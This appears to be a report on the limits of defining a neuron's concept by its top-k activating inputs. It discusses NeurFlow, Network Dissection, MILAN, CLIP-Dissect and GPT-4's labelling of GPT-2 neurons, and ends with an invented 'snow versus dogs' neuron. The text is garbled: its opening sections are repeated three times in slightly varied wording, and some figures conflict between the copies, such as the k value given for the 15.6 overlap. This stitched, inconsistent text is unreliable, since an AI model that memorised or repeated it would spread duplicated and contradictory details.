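# Limits of defining a neuron's concept by its top-k activating inputs

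## Neurons, activations and the top-k definition of a concept

A neural network uses a long series of arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as the label "bee" or a guess at the next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers in that calculation represent. One of their oldest methods is to take one number at a time, find the inputs that make it largest, and treat what those inputs have in common as its meaning.

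A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. In a language model the input is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neuron has one activation per token, so a passage of 64 tokens gives 64 activations. A convolutional network, long the standard kind for images, slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces an activation map, a grid with one number per location. Researchers call this grid a channel and usually count it as one neuron, so they have to reduce it to a single number. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), a method for attaching words to neurons in image networks, takes the mean of the grid. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) uses the maximum instead. The two methods can rank the same images quite differently, because if a neuron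 responds to snow, a small patch of it in one corner gives a high maximum but a low mean.

To describe a neuron, researchers run a set of inputs, called the probing dataset, through the network and record the neuron's activation on each. The probing dataset does not have to be the network's training data, and all later conclusions about the neuron depend on which inputs the probing dataset contains.

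"Concept" is a looser word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. The survey adds that a concept need not have a human name, since a network may divide its inputs in ways for which people have no vocabulary. Methods for describing neurons have to produce a word, sentence, formula or weighted list that a person can read, so they mostly work with a narrower kind of concept, a property of inputs that people can recognise and name, such as "snow" or "sports news".

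Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if its activation is large for both of two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations changes the network behaviour associated with each. The simplest such intervention is ablation, which replaces the activation with zero, its mean or some other value and measures how the output changes. Because the definition requires a large activation for both concepts, a neuron that responds strongly to one and moderately to the other does not clearly qualify.

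### The definition

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, a method for tracing how groups of neurons in an image classifier act on one another, write the top-k definition down as a formula. Let $a$ be a neuron, $D$ a set of image patches, and $\phi_a(v)$ the activation of $a$ on patch $v$. The concept of the neuron is then

$$V_a := \underset{V \subset D,\ |V| = k}{\arg\max} \ \sum_{v \in V} \phi_a(v)$$

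The definition selects the set of exactly $k$ patches with the largest summed activation. This set always consists of the $k$ patches with the highest individual activations, so it can be found by sorting the patches from highest to lowest activation and keeping the first $k$.

The formula literally defines the concept as a set of pictures. Cao and colleagues get a word for it afterwards by asking a multimodal language model to describe what the pictures share. Other researchers define the concept as that shared property. The difference matters little here, so this report uses "top-k definition" for both.

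The formula also discards most of the information in the recorded activations. It treats all patches in the top $k$ equally, even if one has an activation of 9 and another has an activation of 4. It excludes the patch ranked $k+1$, even if that patch's activation is only slightly below the cutoff. It also ignores how the activations below the cutoff are distributed, so a neuron that is silent on all other inputs can have the same concept as one that responds moderately to a tenth of them.

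The concept therefore depends on $k$ and $D$. By default, Cao and colleagues set $k$ to 50. They build $D$ from images that the network assigns to a single class, such as "bee", and cut those images into patches at full, half and quarter size, about 2,500 patches in all. The concept is thus the top 2 per cent of patches from one class. The same neuron will get a different set for "bee" than for "great white shark", and neither set may contain the inputs that activate it most across all the images the network handles.

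They tested whether their results depend on $k$. For each target neuron, their method looks for "core concept neurons", the neurons in the preceding layer whose removal would change the target's top-k set most. Trying every combination is infeasible, so they score each upstream neuron by summing its integrated gradients attributions over the top-k patches, and keep the 16 with the highest absolute scores. They repeated the selection for 50 random neurons with $k$ from 30 to 190 and counted how many of the 16 also appeared at $k = 50$. The average never fell below 14 in either network they studied, GoogLeNet or ResNet50. They conclude that their results are independent of the choice of $k$.

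This result supports NeurFlow but is less informative about concepts, because the test compares lists of upstream neurons, not what the top 30 patches show with what the top 190 show. Part of the agreement is built in, since the top 50 patches all belong to the top 190 and contribute to the same sum. In ResNet50 the overlap falls slightly as $k$ grows, from 15.6 at $k = 40$ to 14.0 at $k = 190$. Even the widest setting covers only the upper end of the list, since 190 patches out of 2,500 are fewer than 8 per cent.

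In their appendix on limitations, Cao and colleagues call the top-k definition common practice and note that other researchers have broadened it to cover a wider range of activations. For future work, they propose a framework that would combine the top-k set with "more distributed neural activation patterns".

### How much of the data each method uses

The definition has several relatives, which differ in what they rank and where they cut.

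Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, rank locations instead of whole pictures. For each channel $k$ (here the letter numbers the channel) they find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed, counting every location of every activation map in the dataset. They enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the regions at or above the threshold, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for each picture $x$. Their probing dataset, Broden, comes with labels for individual pixels, so for each concept $c$ there is a second mask, $L_c(x)$, that marks where the concept really appears. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, totalled over the dataset:

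$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

If the score exceeds 0.04, the channel counts as a detector for the concept. This threshold is low, and a channel may exceed it for several concepts at once. Bau and colleagues note this and keep only the best-scoring label for their analysis. The method therefore discards the weaker 99.5 per cent of activations and then every concept but one.

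A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), defends the tight threshold of 0.5 per cent on the grounds that it brought out fine-grained concepts. With a looser threshold, or none, the labels drift towards general things such as colours, textures and large regions. With a tighter one, the method misses some objects. This is a sensible reason to choose 0.5 per cent when looking for object detectors, but it also shows that the label depends on the threshold. It leaves open whether "large blue region" is a worse account of the neuron than "aeroplane", or an equally true account of a different part of its behaviour.

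Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, start from a definition by threshold. Their exemplar set for neuron $i$ is

$$E_i = \{x \in X : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation and $X$ contains every possible image patch. Nobody can list that set, so in practice they keep the 15 images with the greatest activation and mask out all but the regions above the 99th percentile. Their system, MILAN, then searches for a description $d$ that maximises $\log p(d \mid E_i) - \log p(d)$, in other words a phrase that people would be likely to use for these regions and unlikely to use for just any neuron. (The working version gives the second term a smaller weight, since at full weight the phrases come out disfluent.) The probabilities come from models trained on 60,000 human annotations, and the annotators saw exemplar sets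 and nothing else. Their opening example shows how specific the result can be: a neuron that activates on grass near animals, though not on grass alone. They say plainly that such regions "do not completely characterize the neuron's function", and justify using them by pointing to earlier work that had drawn useful conclusions from the regions alone.

CLIP-Dissect uses more images, though still few. Oikarinen and Weng rely on CLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image, and they need no labelled data. In their preferred version, each image has a probability of belonging to the neuron's example set, based on its rank. The probability falls evenly from 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most to 0.97 for the hundredth, then drops to zero for all the others.

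The best-known example for language models is *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the 5 excerpts (one in 12,000) that contained the highest single activations and showed them to GPT-4 with the activation printed beside each token. GPT-4 then wrote a short description. A second step, called simulation, tests the description. A model uses only the description to predict the neuron's activations on new text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and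 real values. GPT-4 sees low activations only when they fall in an excerpt that also contains a very high one.

The practice has continued with newer models. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of language models, offers an explanation method called *np_max-act*, which shows a model only the top activating tokens and the text around them. According to its listing, the window is 24 tokens around the maximum, and the entries include labels written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the labels describe sparse autoencoder features instead of raw neurons. These features are directions in a layer's activations, learned by a second network so that few are active at once. The labels are short, such as "office", "future" and "exclamation mark". Three different features, in layers 19, 23 and 27 of one Llama model, have the same label, "cute".

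Software libraries make the method a default. The documentation page Interpreto's *TopKInputs or MaxAct*, from a toolkit for language models, sets $k$ to 5, calls the method the most natural way to interpret a concept, and remarks that several papers have used it without describing it. This is probably right, and it helps explain why people so rarely defend the definition, since they may not notice they are using it.

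### Why researchers use it

Finding a neuron's top-k inputs takes little compute. One pass through the probing dataset yields the activations of every neuron, and each neuron's activations then only need to be sorted. Describing what the inputs have in common takes more effort, which grows with the amount of material a person or a model has to read. Lee and colleagues measured the original GPT-4 prompt at 2,338 tokens on average and judged that it could not grow much longer, since most of the models they used could take about 4,096. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 such neurons, so small savings on each description add up.

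This argument has since weakened. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. Even if using ten times as many examples cost ten times as much, the total would be about $13,000.

The top-k set is also easy to interpret, and different people tend to describe it in compatible ways. Bau and colleagues showed raters the 15 strongest patches for units of AlexNet, an early image network, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. For units on which raters had accepted an earlier human description, a second group accepted it again 76 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. Raters accepted the automatic labels less often, from 37 per cent of the time in the first layer to 71 per cent in the last. The experiment did not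 test whether people would agree about the neuron after seeing a wider sample.

The ranking also works on unlabeled inputs. Network Dissection needs a dataset in which someone has labeled every pixel, and it can only find concepts that are among those labels. Working without labels matters most when researchers do not know in advance what they are looking for.

The best argument I know of in these papers is empirical, and comes from Oikarinen and Weng.

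## Neurons, activations and the top-k definition of a concept

A neural network uses a long series of arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as the label "bee" or a guess at the next word. Interpretability research tries to work out what the intermediate numbers represent. One of its oldest methods is to study these numbers one at a time. Researchers find the inputs that produce the highest values of a number, look for what those inputs have in common, and treat that as the number's meaning.

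A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. In a language model, the input is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neuron takes a new value at each token, so a passage of 64 tokens gives 64 activations. A convolutional network, long the standard kind for images, slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called an activation map, with one number per location. Researchers call this grid a channel and usually count it as one neuron, so they have to reduce it to a single number. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), a method for attaching words to neurons in image networks, takes the mean of the grid. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) uses the maximum. For a neuron that responds to snow, a small patch of snow in one corner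 gives a high maximum but a low mean, so the two methods can rank the same images quite differently.

To describe a neuron, researchers run a collection of inputs, called the probing dataset, through the network and record the neuron's activation on each. Any conclusion about the neuron is relative to the probing dataset, which need not be the network's training data.

"Concept" is a looser term than "neuron" or "activation". In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that can be identified across different contexts. They add that a concept need not have a human name, since a network may divide up its inputs in ways people have no words for. Methods for describing neurons mostly use "concept" more narrowly, to mean a property of inputs that people can recognise and name, such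 as "snow" or "sports news". They have little choice, because each method has to produce a description that a person can read, such as a word, a sentence, a formula or a weighted list.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. For a neuron to count as polysemantic, Barez and colleagues require that its activation be large for both of two distinct concepts, and that interventions on those activations change the network's behaviour associated with each. A neuron that responds strongly to one concept and moderately to another does not clearly qualify. The simplest such intervention is ablation, which replaces the activation with zero, its mean or some other value and measures how the output changes.

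### The definition

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, a method for tracing how groups of neurons in an image classifier act on one another, write the top-k definition down as a formula. Let $a$ be a neuron, $D$ a set of image patches, and $\phi_a(v)$ the activation of $a$ on patch $v$. The concept of the neuron is then

$$V_a := \underset{V \subset D,\ |V| = k}{\arg\max} \ \sum_{v \in V} \phi_a(v)$$

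The formula selects the set of exactly $k$ patches with the largest summed activation. This set always consists of the $k$ patches with the highest individual activations, so it can be found by sorting the patches from highest to lowest activation and keeping the first $k$.

Taken literally, the formula defines the concept as a set of pictures. Cao and colleagues then put the concept into words by asking a multimodal language model to describe what the pictures share. Other researchers define the concept as that shared property. The difference rarely matters, and "top-k definition" covers both.

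The formula also discards most of what the experimenter recorded. Once a patch is in the top $k$, its activation no longer matters, so a patch at 9 and a patch at 4 are equal members of the set. The patch at place $k+1$ is excluded, however narrowly it missed. The distribution of activations below the top $k$ doesn't matter either, so a neuron that is silent on all other inputs can have the same concept as one that responds moderately to a tenth of them.

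The concept therefore depends on the choice of $k$ and $D$. Cao and colleagues set $k$ to 50 by default and build $D$ from images that the network assigns to a single class, such as "bee". They cut those images into patches at full size, half size and quarter size, about 2,500 in all, so the concept is the top 2 per cent of patches from one class. The same neuron will get a different set if it is studied through the class "great white shark" instead, and neither set necessarily contains the inputs that activate it most across everything the network handles.

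They tested whether their results depend on $k$. Their method looks for "core concept neurons", the neurons in the preceding layer whose removal would most change a target neuron's top-k set. Testing every combination is infeasible, so they score each upstream neuron by an attribution method called integrated gradients, summed over the top-k patches, and keep the 16 with the highest absolute scores. They repeated this selection for 50 random neurons with $k$ from 30 to 190 and counted how many of the 16 also appeared at $k = 50$. The average was at least 14 in both networks they studied, GoogLeNet and ResNet50. They conclude that their results are independent of the choice of $k$.

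This result supports NeurFlow but is less informative about concepts, because the test compares lists of upstream neurons, not what the top 30 and top 190 patches show. Part of the agreement also comes from overlap between the sets of patches, since the sum over the top 190 includes the top 50. In ResNet50 the overlap between neuron lists falls gradually as $k$ grows, from 15.6 at $k = 40$ to 14.0 at $k = 190$. Even the largest $k$ covers only the upper end of the list, since 190 of 2,500 patches is less than 8 per cent.

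Cao and colleagues acknowledge the larger issue in their appendix on limitations. They call the top-k definition common practice and note that other researchers have broadened it to cover a wider range of activations. They suggest that future work could develop a framework combining the top-k set with "more distributed neural activation patterns".

### How much of the data each method uses

The definition has several relatives, which differ in what they rank and where they cut.

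Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, rank locations instead of whole pictures. For each channel $k$ (here the letter numbers the channel) they find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed, counting every location of every activation map in the dataset. They enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the regions at or above the threshold, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for each picture $x$. Their probing dataset, Broden, comes with labels for individual pixels, so for each concept $c$ there is a second mask, $L_c(x)$, that marks where the concept really appears. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, totalled over the dataset:

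$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

If the score exceeds 0.04, the channel counts as a detector for the concept. This threshold is low, and a channel may exceed it for several concepts at once. Bau and colleagues note this and keep only the best-scoring label for their analysis. The method therefore discards the weaker 99.5 per cent of activations, and then every concept except the best-scoring one.

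A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), defends the tight threshold. With a looser threshold, or none, the labels drift towards general things such as colours, textures and large regions. With a tighter one, the method misses some objects. This is a sensible defence if the goal is to find object detectors. But the results also mean that the label depends on the threshold, and they don't settle whether "large blue region" is a worse account of a neuron than "aeroplane", or an equally true account of a different part of its behaviour.

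Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, start from a threshold too. Their exemplar set for neuron $i$ is

$$E_i = \{x \in X : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation and $X$ contains every possible image patch. Nobody can list that set, so in practice they keep the 15 images with the greatest activation and mask out all but the regions above the 99th percentile. Their system, MILAN, then searches for a description $d$ that maximises $\log p(d \mid E_i) - \log p(d)$, in other words a phrase that people would be likely to use for these regions and unlikely to use for just any neuron. (The working version gives the second term a smaller weight, since at full weight the phrases come out disfluent.) The probabilities come from models that they trained on 60,000 human annotations, and the annotators saw exemplar sets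 and nothing else. Their opening example shows how specific a description can get: a neuron that activates on grass near animals, though not on grass alone. They say plainly that such regions "do not completely characterize the neuron's function", and justify using them by pointing to earlier work that had drawn useful conclusions from the regions alone.

CLIP-Dissect uses more images, though still few. It relies on CLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image. Oikarinen and Weng's preferred version ranks images by how strongly they activate the neuron and uses the rank to set each image's probability of belonging to the neuron's example set. The probability is 0.998 for the top image, falls evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest.

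The best-known case for language models is *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the 5 excerpts with the highest single activations, or one in 12,000, and gave them to GPT-4 with the activation printed beside each token. GPT-4 then wrote a short description. To test the description, a model used it alone to predict the neuron's activations on new text, a step called simulation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The prompt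 for writing the description includes low activations only when they fall in the same excerpt as a very high one.

The practice continues with newer models. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of language models, offers a type of explanation called *np_max-act*, which is based on the top activating tokens and the text around them. Its listing gives the window as 24 tokens around the maximum, and its entries include labels written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of these labels describe sparse autoencoder features, not raw neurons. Such a feature is a direction in a layer's activations, learned by a second network that is trained so that few features are active at once. The labels are terse, such as "office", "future" and "exclamation mark". Three different features, in layers 19, 23 and 27 of one Llama model, have the same label, "cute".

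Software libraries have made the method a default. In Interpreto, a toolkit for language models, the documentation page *TopKInputs or MaxAct* sets $k$ to 5. The page calls the method the most natural way to interpret a concept and says that several papers have used it without describing it.

### Why researchers use it

Finding a neuron's top-k inputs takes little compute. One pass through the probing dataset yields the activations of every neuron, and each neuron's activations then only need to be sorted. Describing the neuron takes more work, which grows with the amount of material a person or a model has to read. Lee and colleagues found that the original GPT-4 prompt averaged 2,338 tokens, while most of the models they used could take about 4,096, and they judged that the prompt could not grow much longer. The description step must also be repeated for every neuron, and GPT-2 XL has 307,200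 of them.

This argument has since weakened because describing features has become much cheaper. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. Even if using ten times as many examples cost ten times as much, it would still be far cheaper than the earlier methods.

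The top-k set is also easy to interpret. People can look at 15 pictures and say what they show, and their descriptions tend to be compatible. Bau and colleagues showed raters the 15 strongest images for units of AlexNet, an early image network, with the active patches highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. For units on which raters had accepted an earlier human description, a second group accepted the same description 76 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. Raters accepted the automatic labels less often, from 37 per cent of the time in the first layer to 71 per cent in the fifth. The raters judged only the strongest patches, so these figures do not measure agreement about weaker ones.

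Ranking inputs by activation also requires no labels, which matters most when researchers do not know in advance what they are looking for. Network Dissection needs a dataset in which someone has labeled the pixels, and it can find only the concepts that were labeled.

Some direct evidence also supports using the top-activating inputs. Oikarinen and Weng tested several ways of matching neurons to concepts on the last layer of ResNet50, where the right answer is known because each neuron stands for one class. Cosine similarity, which uses every image, identified the correct class for 10 per cent of neurons, averaged over four probing datasets. The version that used the top hundred images reached 77 per cent. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to inputs that barely activate the neuron.

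I would not lean on this very hard.

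## Neurons, activations and the top-k definition of a concept

A neural network performs a long series of arithmetic operations to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as the label "bee" or a guess at the next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent. One of their oldest methods is to take one number at a time, find the inputs that make it highest, and treat what those inputs have in common as the number's meaning.

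A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. In a language model, the input arrives as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neuron has a separate activation for each token, so a passage of 64 tokens gives 64 activations. A convolutional network, long the standard kind for images, slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations, one per location. Researchers call this grid a channel and usually count it as one neuron, so they have to reduce it to a single number. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), a method for attaching words to neurons in image networks, uses the mean of the grid. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) uses the maximum. The two can rank the same images differently. If a channel responds to snow, for example, an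 image with a small patch of snow in one corner gives a high maximum but a low mean.

To describe a neuron, researchers run a set of inputs, called the probing dataset, through the network and record the neuron's activation on each. The probing dataset may differ from the training data, and any conclusions about the neuron depend on which probing dataset was used.

"Concept" is a looser word. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. They add that a concept need not have a human name, since a network may divide its inputs in ways people have no words for. Methods for describing neurons mostly work with a narrower kind of concept, a property of inputs that people can recognise and name, such as "snow" or "sports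 news". They are largely limited to such properties because each method has to produce a word, sentence, formula or weighted list that a person can read.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts and are called polysemantic. For a neuron to count as polysemantic, Barez and colleagues require that its activation be large for two distinct concepts and that intervening on those activations change the network's behaviour associated with each. A neuron that responds strongly to one concept and only moderately to another does not clearly qualify. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means replacing the activation with zero, its mean or another value and measuring how the output changes.

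### The definition

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, a method for tracing how groups of neurons in an image classifier act on one another, write the top-k definition down as a formula. Let $a$ be a neuron, $D$ a set of image patches, and $\phi_a(v)$ the activation of $a$ on patch $v$. The concept of the neuron is then

$$V_a := \underset{V \subset D,\ |V| = k}{\arg\max} \ \sum_{v \in V} \phi_a(v)$$

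The definition selects the set of exactly $k$ patches with the largest summed activation. This set always consists of the $k$ patches with the highest individual activations, so computing it amounts to sorting the patches from highest to lowest activation and keeping the first $k$.

Taken literally, the formula defines the concept as a set of pictures. Cao and colleagues put the concept into words only afterwards, by asking a multimodal language model to describe what the pictures share. Other researchers define the concept as that shared property. The difference rarely matters, and this report uses "top-k definition" for both.

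The formula also discards most of the recorded data. It treats every patch in the top $k$ equally, so a patch with an activation of 9 counts the same as one with an activation of 4. The patch ranked $k+1$ is excluded, however narrowly it missed. The formula ignores the distribution of activations below the cutoff, so a neuron that is silent on all other inputs can have the same concept as one that responds moderately to a tenth of them.

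The concept therefore depends on the choice of $k$ and $D$. By default, Cao and colleagues set $k$ to 50. They build $D$ from images that the network assigns to a single class, such as "bee", and cut those images into patches at full size, half size and quarter size, about 2,500 patches in all. The concept is thus the 2 per cent of patches from one class that activate the neuron most. The same neuron will get a different set if the class is "great white shark" instead of "bee", and neither set necessarily contains the inputs that activate it most across all the inputs the network handles.

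Their method looks for each target neuron's "core concept neurons", the neurons in the preceding layer whose removal would most change the target's top-k set. Testing every combination is infeasible, so they score each upstream neuron by an attribution method called integrated gradients, summed over the top-k patches, and keep the 16 with the highest absolute scores. To test whether the choice of $k$ matters, they repeated the selection for 50 random neurons with $k$ from 30 to 190 and counted how many of the 16 also appeared at $k = 50$. The average was at least 14 in both networks they studied, GoogLeNet and ResNet50. They conclude that their results are independent of the choice of $k$.

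This result supports NeurFlow but is less informative about concepts, because the test compares lists of upstream neurons, not what the top 30 and top 190 patches show. Some of the agreement also arises because the top 50 patches are all among the top 190 and contribute to the same sum. In ResNet50, the overlap falls slightly as $k$ grows, from 15.6 at $k = 60$ to 14.0 at $k = 190$. Even the largest setting covers less than 8 per cent of the 2,500 patches, all from the upper end of the list.

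In their appendix on limitations, Cao and colleagues call the top-k definition common practice and note that other researchers have broadened it to cover a wider range of activations. They leave to future work a framework that would combine the top-k set with "more distributed neural activation patterns".

### How much of the data each method uses

The definition has several relatives, which differ in what they rank and where they cut.

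Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, rank locations instead of whole pictures. For each channel $k$ (here the letter numbers the channel) they find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed, counting every location of every activation map in the dataset. They enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the regions at or above the threshold, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for each picture $x$. Their probing dataset, Broden, comes with labels for individual pixels, so for each concept $c$ there is a second mask, $L_c(x)$, that marks where the concept really appears. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, totalled over the dataset:

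$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

If the score exceeds 0.04, the channel counts as a detector for the concept. This threshold is low, and a channel may exceed it for several concepts at once. Bau and colleagues note this and keep only the best-scoring label for their analysis. So the method discards the weaker 99.5 per cent of activations, and then every concept but one.

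A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), defends the tight threshold. With a looser threshold, or none, the labels drift towards general things such as colours, textures and large regions. With a tighter one, the method misses some objects. This reasoning is sensible if the goal is to find object detectors. But it also means the label depends on the threshold, and it leaves open whether "large blue region" describes a neuron less accurately than "aeroplane", or describes a different part of its behaviour equally accurately.

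Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, start from a threshold too. Their exemplar set for neuron $i$ is

$$E_i = \{x \in X : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation and $X$ contains every possible image patch. Nobody can list that set, so in practice they keep the 15 images with the greatest activation and mask out all but the regions above the 99th percentile. Their system, MILAN, then searches for a description $d$ that maximises $\log p(d \mid E_i) - \log p(d)$, in other words a phrase that people would be likely to use for these regions and unlikely to use for just any neuron. (The working version gives the second term a smaller weight, since at full weight the phrases come out disfluent.) The probabilities come from models that they trained on 60,000 human annotations, and the annotators saw exemplar sets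 and nothing else. Their opening example shows how specific a description can get: a neuron that activates on grass near animals, though not on grass alone. They say plainly that such regions "do not completely characterize the neuron's function", and justify using them by pointing to earlier work that had drawn useful conclusions from the regions alone.

CLIP-Dissect uses more images, though still few. It relies on CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. In Oikarinen and Weng's preferred version, an image's probability of belonging to the neuron's example set depends on its rank. The probability is 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most strongly, falls evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all the others.

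The best-known case for language models is *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure. The researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the 5 excerpts with the highest single activations, or one in 12,000, and gave them to GPT-4 with the activation printed beside each token. The prompt therefore included low activations only if they fell in the same excerpt as a very high one. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of the neuron. To check it, a model predicted the neuron's activations on new text from the description alone,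 a step called simulation. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The practice is still used on newer models. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of language models, offers a type of explanation called *np_max-act*, based on the top activating tokens and the text around them. Its listing gives the window as 24 tokens around the maximum, and its entries include labels written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of them describe sparse autoencoder features, not raw neurons. Such a feature is a direction in a layer's activations, learned by a second network so that few of these directions are active at once. The labels are short, such as "office", "future" and "exclamation mark". Three different features, in layers 19, 23 and 27 of one Llama model, have the same label, "cute".

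Software libraries have made the method a default. The documentation page *TopKInputs or MaxAct*, from the language model toolkit Interpreto, sets $k$ to 5. It calls the method the most natural way to interpret a concept and says that several papers have used it without describing it.

### Why researchers use it

Finding a neuron's top-k inputs takes little compute. One pass through the probing dataset yields every neuron's activations, and then the inputs only need to be sorted for each neuron. Describing the neuron takes more work, and that work grows with the amount of material a person or a model has to read. Lee and colleagues measured the original GPT-4 prompt at 2,338 tokens on average, while most of the models they used could take about 4,096. They judged that the prompt could not grow much longer. GPT-2 XL also has 307,200 neurons to describe.

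This argument has since weakened. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open tools for this work, estimated that describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. Even if using ten times as many examples raised the cost tenfold, to about $13,000, it would still be far below $200,000.

The top-k set is also easy to interpret, because anyone can look at 15 pictures and say what they show, and different people tend to give compatible descriptions. Bau and colleagues showed raters the 15 strongest images for units of AlexNet, an early image network, with the active patches highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. When raters had already accepted a human description of a unit, a second group accepted it 76 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the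 layer. Raters accepted the automatic labels less often, from 37 per cent of the time in the first layer to 71 per cent in the fifth. So people can agree on what the strongest patches show, but the raters did not judge weaker ones.

Ranking inputs by activation also requires no labels, which matters most when researchers do not know in advance what they are looking for. Network Dissection, by contrast, needs a dataset with pixels labeled by concept, and it can find only those concepts.

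There is also some direct evidence for focusing on the top-activating inputs. Oikarinen and Weng tested several ways of matching neurons to concepts on the last layer of ResNet50, where the right answer is known because each neuron stands for one class. Cosine similarity, which uses every image, named the correct class for 10 per cent of neurons, averaged over four probing datasets. The version that used the top hundred images reached 77 per cent. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to inputs that barely activate the neuron.

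This supports the top-k definition less than it seems to. Training pushes a last-layer neuron to respond to one class above all others, so its top activating images are the right place to look for its concept. That isn't guaranteed for a neuron in the middle of the network. Cosine similarity also may not have done poorly because it takes in a broad range of images. A measure that used the strongest 5 per cent of images got 68 per cent of the classes right, while one that used only the strongest 28 images got 61 per cent. Oikarinen and Weng list among their limitations that some neurons may "perform different functions at different activation ranges", which their method and most others would miss.

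There is less evidence for language models. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-4 work, reports over 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8 in simulation, about 0.3 per cent of the total. Even for these, it claims only that the description accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

### An invented neuron

A made-up case shows what is at stake. Suppose a probing dataset of 10,000 images and a neuron that responds to them as follows.

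| Images | Number | Activation on each | Summed activation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 40 | 9 | 360 | 6.5% |
| Dogs | 600 | 4 | 2,400 | 43% |
| Everything else | 9,360 | 0.3 | 2,808 | 50% |

Snow accounts for 6.5 per cent of this neuron's total activation, and dogs account for nearly seven times as much. But the 20 images that activate it most all show snow, so anyone who looked at them would call it a snow neuron.

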